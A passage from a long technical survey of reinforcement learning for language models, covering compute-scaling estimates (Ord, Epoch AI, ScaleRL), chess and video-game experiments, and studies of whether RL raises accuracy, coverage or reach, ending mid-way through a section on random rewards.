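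With a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and no baseline, the policy gradient on fresh rollouts is the same as next-token training on the successful ones, apart from a scaling factor. This weakens one piece of evidence in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*. The essay notes that fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts works less well than RL, despite supplying a correction at every token, and concludes that the training objective must make the difference. But the model wrote those tokens itself, so the only new information is which attempts succeeded. RL's advantage has to come from the baseline, which lets it learn from failures too, and from replacing the rollouts as the policy changes.

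The essay does accept that a few million bits are enough only when the model is already close to being able to do the task. They would never teach it a language from scratch. This is why developers now put so much effort into mid-training, a stage of next-token training on text that resembles the coming RL tasks, so that some rollouts succeed when RL begins.

### Ord's reading of OpenAI's graphs

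Ord turned from theory to measurements in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, published in October 2025 and revised in November. When OpenAI announced o1, it showed two graphs of the model's AIME score. One shows the score rising with the compute used for RL, and the other shows it rising with the compute used for answering (inference). Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover a factor of about 100.

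Over that hundredfold range, more inference raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, and more RL raised it from about 33% to about 66%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so the same improvement needs twice as many tenfold increases. Ord concludes that it takes 10,000 times more RL to match 100 times more inference. Small errors in reading the graphs can change this estimate a lot, because the slope affects an exponent. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a 60-point rise would take about 4,300 times more RL.

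Later OpenAI graphs are consistent with the estimate. On another version of AIME, scores rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold across o1 and o3. With about ten times as much RL compute as o1, o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. GPT-5 had a similar lead over o3, which fits the estimate if its RL compute was another ten times greater, as Ord assumes.

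The comparison with pretraining is less certain. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, estimated that 1,000 times more inference compute improves performance about as much as 100 times more training compute. Ord takes RL to need twice as many tenfold increases as inference, which gives 1,000,000 times more RL compute for a gain the size of one GPT generation. If RL needed only one and a half times as many, the figure would be about 30,000.

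Poor returns hardly mattered while RL was cheap. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pretraining. Once the two cost the same, multiplying RL by ten raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining. A chart from xAI suggested in July 2025 that its Grok 4 had reached that point. Ord thought that a further 10 or 100 times more RL might bring "another jump or two in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5", and that scaling would then no longer be cheap. In the October version, he had thought only one more jump possible, from a tenfold increase.

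On this view, the remaining way to improve models would be longer thinking, which costs money every time someone uses the model. Ord argues that RL's gains already came mainly from longer thinking. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably derived from Sonnet 3.6, did only a little better than its predecessor when their answers were the same length. Most of its improvement came from using about 30 times as many tokens.

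### Epoch's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) advises taking the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt", because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axes and the slopes are based on a handful of points. The missing numbers are no longer much of a problem, since Ord's revised text reproduces a version of the o1 graphs with relative numbers on the axes, which confirm the factor of 100. But there are still only a few points, all from one company.

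Changes in algorithms are a bigger problem for the estimate. A slope measured on o1 reflects OpenAI's RL methods in 2024. Epoch AI points to a later study in which performance rose with compute more than twice as steeply under the best recipe as under GRPO, though the study used far less compute than o1. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a small part of the budget. It has probably improved its methods since, largely through better and more varied tasks.

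Epoch AI agrees that, for tasks a model can already solve with enough inference, more inference is often the more efficient choice. But RL also makes some tasks possible that no amount of inference would have solved before, and for those tasks there is no exchange rate between RL and inference. For example, if a model's score levels off at 40% however long it thinks, no amount of extra inference can match the RL that raises it to 60%.

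The reply also disputes that long thinking will stay expensive. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance generally falls very roughly five to ten times a year, and warns that small models trained to imitate large ones may look better on benchmarks than they are. If prices keep falling, a given ability will not stay expensive, but people who want the best available model will benefit less because they pay the full price each time a better one comes out.

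### The forecast a year later

Ord's accounting has held up well. RL is no longer a small part of total compute. If it made up 55% of a company's compute, a tenfold increase in RL would multiply the company's total about sixfold. Reliance on inference has also kept growing.

Time horizons and FrontierMath scores have grown more than the phrase "another jump or two" suggests. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and credits post-training and RL with all the gains of those 18 months. Smaller companies have followed. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post and not a strong source, the coding company Cursor trained Composer 1.5 with 20 times more RL than before on the same base model, and used more compute for this than for the base model's pretraining.

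None of this refutes the slope. Ord allowed for up to 100 times more RL, and the RL run for Reflection's Beam was about 50 times as long in GPU-hours as R1's, so the growth so far may still be within that limit. Companies have also had more money, better training tasks and new base models. On the evidence to date, Ord was about right on when cheap scaling would end and too pessimistic about how much progress would come first. His forecast that RL will add little once budgets have to grow in step with it has hardly been tested.

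### ScaleRL and the S-shaped curve

OpenAI's graphs cannot show what happens when only the training recipe changes. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on that question, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems. Every 100 updates they tested the model on 1,000 problems held out from the training set, with 16 answers to each. After an early phase of fast improvement, the average score followed this curve:

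R_C = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the RL computation spent so far and R_C the score at that point. R_0 is the score at the start. A is the ceiling, the score that the run would approach with unlimited computation, so A − R_0 is all the improvement available. C_mid is the computation at which half of that improvement has arrived. B sets how sharply the curve rises around the midpoint. The share of the available improvement achieved looks like this for two values of B:

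| Computation spent | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of C_mid | 9% | 1% |
| C_mid | 50% | 50% |
| Three times C_mid | 75% | 90% |
| Ten times C_mid | 91% | 99% |

The team combined the choices that worked best into a recipe named ScaleRL, for which B was about 2. For the main test, they fitted the curve to the part of a run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, then let the run continue to 100,000. The curve predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the score levelled off near 0.65. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse on the same data, predicting a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solved every problem. When the fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law predicted 0.74.

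Some design choices change the ceiling, while others mainly change how fast a run approaches it. The software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them round differently, so they compute slightly different probabilities, and RL is very sensitive to the mismatch. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer rollouts and larger batches slowed early training but raised the ceiling, so anyone choosing between settings after a short trial would have picked the wrong one. Khatri and colleagues also tested GRPO's disputed division by the standard deviation, and got similar results whether they applied it per question, across the whole batch or not at all.

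These effects overlap. When the team removed single components from the finished recipe, most ceilings barely changed, and the main effect was slower learning. Three repeats of the same run gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so differences below about 0.02 are not meaningful.

Because the curve is S-shaped, ten times more RL compute improves performance very little at the start, a lot in the middle and almost not at all near the ceiling. Ord notes that the straight lines in OpenAI's graphs are presumably the middle of such a curve. If so, extending them would be too optimistic for a fixed model on fixed data. But companies do not keep the model and data fixed, and changing the model or adding problems can start a new curve with a higher ceiling. In the ScaleRL runs, more compute meant more passes over the same problems, and a larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model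 while using a sixth as much RL compute.

### Chess: dividing a budget between pretraining and RL

The ScaleRL curve applies to a fixed pretrained model, but a company has to decide how good to make that model before RL starts. Trying many combinations of pretraining and RL with ordinary language models would cost far too much, so Shen, Li and colleagues used chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026).

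Their models are language models that read and write only chess moves. The vocabulary has 81 tokens, and each move takes four of them: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a flag for special cases such as check. Training followed the usual order for language models. The models first learned to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess, using a collection of 54 billion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning then taught them to write several possible continuations before choosing a move, which takes the place of reasoning in words. Finally, the team used GRPO for RL on puzzles with one correct line of play. A rollout earned a reward of 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise.

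Shen and colleagues pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters. They then ran RL on 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, using four sizes from 20 million to 680 million. For each total compute budget, they looked for the split between pretraining and RL that gave the best pass@1. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. At small budgets, starting RL early gave worse results because the additional RL did not make up for the weaker starting point. As the budget grew, further pretraining helped less and less, and RL became the better use of additional compute. These are shares of calculations, so they are not comparable with shares of GPU-hours like Beam's.

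The team summarised the runs in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the pass@1 score after RL with compute C. L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts human games it has not seen. f converts that loss into the expected score at a fixed amount of RL compute, C_ref. g is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and it depends on the number of parameters N and pretraining tokens T. The formula is a straight line when C is on a logarithmic axis because most runs stopped well before their ceilings.

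Pretraining loss was a strong predictor of the score after RL. Lower loss went with higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at the smallest amount of RL and 0.99 at the largest. Each tenfold increase in pretraining tokens also raised the gain from a tenfold increase in RL by between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points. When the team left out one run and predicted its score from the others, the typical error was 2 points. The error was almost 5 points when they predicted the 680-million-parameter model's score from the smaller models.

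The steeper gains may partly reflect where each model stood on the S-curve. A poorly pretrained model that is still on the flat early part will show a shallow slope, even if it would later improve as fast as a better pretrained one. The team found the opposite effect on the easiest puzzles, where the strongest models had little left to gain. They therefore describe the relation as a local trend that holds for puzzles of medium difficulty.

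If the relation holds for large language models, it weakens the comparison that produced Ord's millionfold figure, which treats pretraining and RL as two ways to get the same improvement. In the chess runs, each increased the benefit of the other. A company that improves its base model would therefore gain more from every later increase in RL, and a ratio of RL to pretraining compute measured on one base model would not include that gain.

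There is some evidence beyond chess, though it comes from a single language model with 1 billion parameters. Shen and colleagues pretrained it on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and ran RL from 14 checkpoints. The longer the model had pretrained, the faster it improved during RL and the better it performed afterwards.

### What RL changed in the chess models

RL raised pass@1 in every chess run. Pass@16 also improved in the 20-million model, mostly near the start of RL. In the larger models it stayed nearly flat or fell slightly, and extra pretraining often improved it more than extra RL did. To find out why, Shen and colleagues calculated each legal move's probability under the model before and after RL, averaged over 128 written analyses of the position.

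RL's effect on the model's move probabilities varied a good deal from one position to another. If RL only made the model more decisive, it would raise the odds of the model's favourite moves by one consistent rule everywhere, but that rule fitted the data only moderately well. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favoured while the correct one stayed out of the top three. In pass@16, the gains from lifting correct moves and the losses from strengthening wrong ones largely cancel.

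The team describes the rescued moves as "nearly absent" before RL, but its 5% threshold for this is generous. A move with a probability of 4% turns up at least once in 16 attempts about half the time, so GRPO would regularly have had an example to reinforce. Successes are much rarer when a puzzle needs several such moves in a row, because the probabilities multiply. Two moves at 4% each succeed together about once in 600 tries. The result shows that RL can do more than strengthen a model's first choice, but not that it finds moves the model would never have played.

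In their written analyses, the models also considered more and better alternatives after RL, and more often chose the best move they had considered. They did not look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines longer than five moves.

Shen and colleagues warn against applying the numbers to language models. Chess has a tiny vocabulary, allows exact checking and requires no knowledge of the world, and each of their puzzles has a single accepted answer. The qualitative pattern may carry over.

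### Games in which the trend reverses

The tasks in both studies had one reward for one kind of success. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) studied richer environments in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, which Google DeepMind released in October. They trained agents from scratch on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. These agents are not language models, and they learn with an older method that uses a critic.

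Average game score was hard to predict because equal gains in score do not reflect equal gains in skill. The team therefore used the Elo rating from chess. They had every pair of agents play the same levels separately, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and calculated ratings from the wins. Elo rose almost linearly with the logarithm of computation. A line fitted to small runs predicted the win rates of runs with ten times more computation to within about 6 percentage points. At 100 times more, it overestimated the win rate by about 11 points in both games. That was still accurate enough to plan a Craftax run that reached 54.0% of the maximum score. The previous best was 20.6%, though the new agent played about 34 times as many frames.

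Zheng and colleagues found a range of compute budgets in Craftax where the smooth trend reversed. A larger network beat a smaller one at a low budget, lost to it at three times that budget, and beat it again at ten times. They conjecture that the agents first learned to fight enemies and later learned to enter a dungeon, which earns more reward. On this account, the agents stopped fighting because they didn't need to fight on the first level to get into the dungeon. They had swapped one skill for another and needed no additional capacity, so the smaller network had the advantage because it could train on more gameplay with the same compute. The success rates for the two skills during training fit this explanation.

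On this basis the team argues that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary RL environments. Training on a text corpus makes a model fit more and more at once, whereas an environment with several rewards can make a policy drop one skill for another, at a point that depends on the environment's details. Developers now train language models on large mixtures of tasks, where something similar could happen, though the effect might average out over thousands of tasks. Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and code together and got a clean curve for each, but they tested only these two kinds of task, and both have a straightforward check for correctness.

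### How far the predictions reach

The word "predictable" covers very different distances in these studies:

| Source | Fitted on | Predicted | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | up to 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours | 2 times |
| Khatri and colleagues, larger model | up to 16,000 GPU-hours | 45,000 GPU-hours | 2.8 times |
| Shen and colleagues | up to 200 million parameters | 680 million parameters | 3.4 times |
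| Zheng and colleagues | up to 10¹⁷ calculations | 10¹⁹ calculations | 100 times |
| Ord | about 10,000-fold growth in RL | the next 1,000,000-fold | 1,000,000 times |

The researchers checked the predictions in the first four rows against actual runs, but nobody can yet check the projection in the last row. Beam's RL run used about 70 times as many GPU-hours as the longest run of Khatri and colleagues, so even the best-tested curve for language models covers far less compute than current runs use.

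Within its range, a small-scale curve is useful for choosing between recipes. It can reveal a method that leads early and then stalls, if the trial is long enough for the curve to flatten. The ceiling does not transfer to a frontier run, because it shifted with model size, rollout length and batch size, all of which differ there.

A curve that fits results well on one set of problems may also be a poor guide to performance on others. In some small-batch runs, Khatri and colleagues saw scores keep rising on held-out problems of the kind used in training while progress on other benchmarks stalled. A curve fitted to the held-out scores would have correctly predicted that they would rise, but it would have missed the stall. Companies can measure both on their own large runs, while outsiders have a few graphs from OpenAI, most of them about one mathematics competition.

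## Controlled experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

A compute curve can predict how far a score will rise but does not show whether the model has learned to do anything new. Researchers test this by comparing what a model can do before and after RL training. Such experiments have multiplied since early 2025, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other. Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments measure different things.

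### The argument that RL cannot teach anything new

Sceptics argue that RL can only increase the frequency of solutions that the policy already finds occasionally. RL learns only from the policy's own rollouts, and a group in which every rollout fails contributes nothing to the update, so the policy learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

Most of this is correct, and it matters in practice. If the policy solves a problem 0.1% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts contains a success only about 1.6% of the time. If training uses that problem ten times, with one group each time, there is an 85% chance that it never produces a correct answer to reinforce. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) applies the same reasoning within a single rollout. If the policy often reaches a state from which it rarely recovers, RL can learn how to continue from there only through the few recoveries it samples.

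The signal can also disappear on problems that the policy partly solves. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a model that had already learned from good demonstrations. On 95 of the 160 harder tasks where it still lost points, three attempts all received the same score because the model kept missing the same requirement. Identical scores produce no advantage, whether they are all 0.5 or all zero. The paper suggests that this is likely why GRPO then added so little, but does not test that explanation.

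The conclusion goes too far, however, because all problems share the same parameters, and an update made for one changes the policy's behaviour on others. Practice on easier problems might raise the success rate on a hard one from practically zero to 1%, after which the hard problem provides a training signal of its own. An unsolved problem cannot teach the model directly, but it need not stay unsolved, and only experiments can show how often it does.

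### Accuracy, coverage and reach

People who ask whether RL adds abilities may be asking about accuracy, coverage or reach. Accuracy is pass@1, the success rate in a single try. Coverage is pass@k for some large k, such as 1,024. Reach is the ability to solve problems that the original model would not solve with any number of tries.

Nobody can measure reach directly. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unrestricted sampling it would eventually write a correct answer to anything. (Most evaluations exclude the least likely tokens, which makes some texts impossible, but that limit comes from the sampling settings.) An experimenter can only observe a run of failures, and even if a model fails 1,024 times out of 1,024, its true success rate could be as high as 0.29%. A problem that a study describes as newly solvable is therefore one where successes were previously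 too rare to show up.

Accuracy largely determines whether a model can do long tasks. Suppose a task has twenty steps, all of them must succeed, and errors are independent. At 90% reliability per step, the model finishes the task 12% of the time, and at 99%, about 82% of the time. With a hundred steps, the figures are about 1 in 38,000 and 37%. A model can therefore go from almost never finishing a long task to often finishing it without learning any new kind of step. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so their success falls less steeply with length, but they still finish more long tasks when each step is more reliable. RL could have produced much of the recent growth in time horizons just by making short steps more reliable.

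### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave the sceptical argument its best-known experimental support. They compared models trained by RL, mostly by other groups, with the models from which that training had started. For mathematics, the starting models were chiefly Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They also tested programming and problems with images. Both models in each pair got the same prompt and sampling settings.

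With one try, the RL-trained models were ahead. As the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries. Two models with especially strong RL training, one of them from *DAPO*, were nearly 30 points ahead of their base models with one try but still lost the lead with more tries.

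A base model with hundreds of tries may hit the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 such questions it answered, and the RL-trained model had one for 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six and the RL-trained model for four of six. Programming gives firmer evidence because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

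The team also calculated how likely the base model was to write the RL-trained model's solutions, and concluded that the base model could already produce them. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did widen coverage. The six RL algorithms tested differed little, and all left a large gap between the trained model's accuracy in one try and the base model's coverage in 256 tries.

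For the models tested, this is good evidence that RL raised accuracy but reduced coverage. It is weaker evidence that the base model limits what RL can do, because average coverage can fall while some problems become solvable for the first time. The comparison also used a fairly low temperature, the setting that controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. RL itself makes a model's answers less varied, so at the same low temperature the trained model probably loses some coverage that a higher setting would restore. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods, and suggested larger runs and tasks with many rounds of interaction as ways past the limit.

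### Coverage that moves both ways

Liu and colleagues replied within weeks with *ProRL* (2025), which reported that RL does expand coverage if training goes on long enough. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a Berkeley study, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that both sides had described real effects. They wrote that the gains from prolonged training came mainly where the base model's coverage started low, and their own results follow a similar pattern.

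They trained two models with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. (The Gemma model had already been through instruction training, so it was not a base model in the strict sense.) Training lasted 200 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 rollouts per problem, or about 1.6 million rollouts in all. They then sampled 1,024 answers to every test problem. All figures are percentages, before and after RL:

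| Test | Qwen, 1 try | Qwen, 1,024 tries | Gemma, 1 try | Gemma, 1,024 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 73 → 87 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81 → 83 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 16 → 33 | 90 → 83 | 24 → 28 | 80 → 77 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 12 → 24 | 77 → 83 | 18 → 21 | 67 → 60 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 20 → 26 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23 → 21 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34 → 51 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16 → 30 |

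On mathematics, coverage fell in five of the six comparisons, much as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, where a model must plan how to move boxes to their targets, coverage rose from 34% to 51% for Qwen and nearly doubled for Gemma, although neither model had trained on anything like it.

The changes on AIME are very fragile. Qwen's drop on the 2024 problems comes from two questions that the trained model never solved. In 1,024 tries, the base model had solved one of them three times and the other once. Qwen's rise on the 2025 problems also comes from two questions, one of which the trained model solved only once. Cheng and colleagues calculate that when only two questions change, both will change in the same direction by chance half the time. Any study that uses AIME to measure coverage at large k has this problem.

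Some gains on individual problems are far too large to be luck. In one BoxNet puzzle, the model must deliver three boxes, moving one of them to a neighbouring square first. Gemma failed it in all 1,024 tries before training and solved it 749 times afterwards. Some losses are equally clear. When the team added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training, accuracy on CodeContests rose from 20% to 32%, but coverage fell. One of the problems is to sum all pairwise differences among up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 tries, in at least one case by sorting the numbers first, but every program the model wrote after RL was too slow.

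These cases confirm that training on one kind of problem changes behaviour on another, which the sceptical argument does not account for. Performance on the other problem can improve or decline. Mathematics training raised Qwen's score on a programming test from 29% to 35% and cut its score on a tool-use test from 31% to 23%, while Gemma's score on the same tool-use test rose from 43% to 53%.

### Fewer routes, and some unfamiliar ones

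Cheng and colleagues also looked at how Qwen solved problems. For each of 240 questions, they took 16 answers from each version of the model and had another language model sort them by solution route. Two answers share a route if they rest on the same main idea, even if they use different notation or contain mistakes. For example, searching through all cases and simplifying the algebra are different routes.

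RL reduced the average number of routes per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers followed a route that was absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 trained answers used binary search, which is much faster.

The 12.7% shows a clear shift in which methods the model uses, but it doesn't distinguish new methods from ones the base model used rarely. A method that the base model uses 5% of the time is missing from a sample of 16 answers 44% of the time, so a second batch of base answers would also contain some methods absent from the first. Even in the binary-search example, the base model could have been using that method up to 17% of the time without it appearing in the sample.

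The team's theory explains how rare routes alone could produce most of these results. It treats the model as first choosing a strategy z for a problem x and then writing an answer y with it:

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

Training problems that resemble a new problem pull its choice of strategy towards whatever worked on them. In the theory's limiting case, RL eliminates all strategies except those with the most support from training, and keeps the survivors in their original proportions. The chance of choosing a strategy that works becomes

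P(works after RL) = π₀(favoured and works) / π₀(favoured)

where π₀ is the original model's probability. Suppose a model uses strategies A, B and C on 60%, 30% and 10% of its tries, and only C works on some new problem. If training favours B and C, success rises from 10% to 10/40, or 25%. If training favours A and B, it falls to zero. Coverage in N tries depends most on problems with a success rate near 1/N, so it widens when RL favours rare strategies that work and narrows when it suppresses them.

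This shows that wider coverage does not require new strategies. It doesn't show that RL never creates any, because the theory assumes a fixed list of strategies. The theory also assumes that training problems share no features, and the coverage result assumes that the model always carries out a valid strategy correctly.

Cheng and colleagues derived both the S-shaped curve of Khatri and colleagues and the straight line that other groups use from the same theory, as approximations over a limited range of compute. They fitted both to the first 200 steps and continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The predictions were good for mathematics and for average scores, but less reliable for programming and planning. The straight line did better on the run with mathematics alone, while the S-curve did better when programming was included, so a good fit early in training did not show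 which curve would better predict later results.

### Which errors GRPO removes

An experiment from November 2026 makes the trade between accuracy and coverage more precise. Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, divided a model's errors into four layers according to what it would take to remove them. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained for 150 steps of GRPO on mathematics. The layers add up exactly to the share of single tries that fail on MATH-500:

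| What would remove the error | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at a lower temperature | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| Taking the most common of 16 answers | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Using the answer key to pick the best of 16 answers | 15.6% | 16.8% |
| Nothing: all 16 answers are wrong | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| All errors | 61.2% | 48.6% |

The whole improvement came from removing errors that a user could have removed without any training, by lowering the temperature and taking a vote among sampled answers. GRPO made the model give its most common answer more consistently. Where that answer was wrong and the correct one was less common, the model did no better or slightly worse.

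Fan traces this to the training objective. If q(a) is the probability that the model ends up with answer a, then accuracy in one try splits into two parts:

pass@1 = ½ · Brier score + ½ · Σ q(a)²

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, is highest when the stated probabilities match the true frequencies. The sum on the right is the chance that two independent tries give the same answer. It rises whenever the model's answers become more consistent, whether they are right or wrong.

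This matters for problems that the model cannot tell apart. Suppose the answer is A for 70% of a set of problems and B for the other 30%, which contain a condition the model fails to detect. If it answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it is right in 58% of single tries, and 16 tries almost always include the correct answer. If it always answers A, accuracy rises to 70%, but coverage drops to 70% and the B problems no longer provide any training signal. Training for accuracy favours always answering A. If the model later became able to detect the condition, it would have no correct B answers to learn from.

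Fan proposes an algorithm that trains on the Brier score for most of the run. In simulations, it preserved minority answers that GRPO lost. The measured breakdown comes from one small model and a run of about 38,000 rollouts, so it may not describe much longer training. The breakdown fits Yue and colleagues' results well, but it cannot explain Gemma's 749 solutions to a puzzle that Gemma had never solved before.

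Fan's other tests show that a gain in accuracy can come largely from trivial causes. In 25 steps, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 9% to 63% on MATH-500, largely by stopping it from repeating the question over and over. RL mainly taught another small model, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions, to finish within the length limit. Most of its gain disappeared once Fan made the version without RL give an answer at that limit.

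### Correct answers against confident ones

If RL only makes a model more likely to produce the outputs it already favours, rewarding those outputs should work as well as rewarding correct answers. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) tested this in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* by changing only the reward. One set of runs rewarded rollouts for a correct final answer, while the other used the logarithm of each rollout's probability under the original model as the reward, so training favoured the outputs that model was already most likely to produce.

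On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 66.9% when rewarded for correct answers. When rewarded for likely text, it peaked at 63.5% and then collapsed to 19.6%, because the most likely texts tend to be short and the model learned to stop early. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored at best 45.5% when rewarded for likely text, compared with 51.5% when rewarded for correct answers. Rewarding correct answers was also consistently better for a stronger model on harder competition problems.

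This is consistent with Fan, because the two papers use "sharpening" to mean different things. Mittal and colleagues concentrated probability on the most likely complete text, while Fan measured how probability concentrates on the most likely final answer, which a model may reach through thousands of different texts. Checking answers clearly adds something that text probability lacks. But for Qwen2.5 on easier problems, a reward with no information about correctness came within 4 points of a reward that had this information, as long as training stopped in time.

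### Composing skills

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, designed an experiment to address the gap in the sceptical argument. They invented four small algebraic systems, so the systems could not have appeared in pretraining data. In one, an element is a set of three letters, and combining two elements means adding the letters' positions in the alphabet. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with GRPO for 100 steps on single operations only, then tested them on problems that required two to five operations in a row.

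After training, the models reached a success rate of at least 12.5%, the team's threshold for a reliable skill, on 22.6% of the problems they had failed in all 128 tries before training. Their average success rate on the problems that met this threshold was about 60%. The models had never practised a problem with more than one operation, so the training signal must have come entirely from easier problems.

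The explanation is that success rates on separate steps multiply, which is also why accuracy matters in long tasks. If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, it gets all five right 0.24% of the time, and 128 tries will usually contain no success. At 70% per step, it gets all five right 17% of the time. In the experiment, the product of the success rates on the separate steps predicted success on the full problem well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

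Wang and colleagues count this as a new ability. A sceptic could answer that, with a 0.24% success rate, the base model would probably have solved the problem within 1,024 tries, so RL only made an existing solution more frequent. Both descriptions are accurate. But in practice, RL turned a model that almost always failed at a kind of task into one that usually succeeds, which the argument from missing signal had seemed to rule out.

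Here too, making steps more reliable has a drawback. The Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations that they had previously mastered, while Qwen mostly did not. The setting is also unusually favourable, because each problem divides cleanly into steps that the model has practised. A research problem may need a step that nobody has thought to train.

The chess experiments described earlier showed a similar mix of gains and losses.

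### Giving the model a first success

Developers can also deal with the missing signal by making sure that some rollouts succeed. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 256 answers from a model to each training problem and sorted the problems by how many tries it needed. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions to ten problems it could barely solve and ten just beyond its limit, before training it with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They ran this cycle three times, remeasuring the model's limit each time.

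Across five models, average coverage in 256 tries was 9.8 percentage points higher than that of the starting models. Ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The test sets were MATH500 and the two small AIME sets, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

In the curriculum experiment, the model learned from someone else's solutions, so the result is not evidence about RL alone. But the teaching covered only about twenty problems per cycle. If that is enough for RL to work on problems it could not otherwise learn from, the missing signal is more of an engineering problem than a fundamental limit. Large developers already try to solve this problem through mid-training and tasks of graded difficulty.

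### A trillion parameters

Nearly all these experiments used models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), from Renmin University and the Chinese company Ant Group, ran RL on a trillion-parameter base model without supervised fine-tuning first. For comparison, they ran the same training on a model with 104 billion parameters. The larger model solved 89% of AIME 2024 problems in single attempts after 3,600 steps, while the smaller one reached 72% after 5,200.

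Coverage in 1,024 tries rose early in the larger model's training and then levelled off, while accuracy kept climbing. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that RL first discovers and then sharpens. They suggest that each side of the dispute is right about a different stage of training.

The early rise is hard to reconcile with the claim that RL only narrows what a model can solve. It might partly reflect simpler lessons, such as finishing an answer in the required format, which the small models also learned first. A plateau also doesn't prove that discovery has stopped, because coverage levels off too when a test has few unsolved problems left. The team calls the knowledge from pretraining a "rigid upper bound" that RL cannot get past, but their experiment doesn't test that, because they had a single run with a trillion-parameter model, on mathematics, and no way to vary what the model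 had learned beforehand.

Ring-Zero also supports Yue and colleagues on distillation, showing that it can help a small model more than RL does. After fine-tuning on the larger model's solutions, the smaller model scored 86% on AIME 2024, 15 points more than it had reached through its own RL.

### When random rewards work

The strangest result in this literature appeared in May 2025. Researchers at the University of Washington trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, some of them deliberately useless, and almost all of them raised its score on MATH-500. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, written by a contributor to the study, gives these gains:

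| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 24.6 |
| Agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers | 23.2 |
| An incorrect answer | 21.2 |
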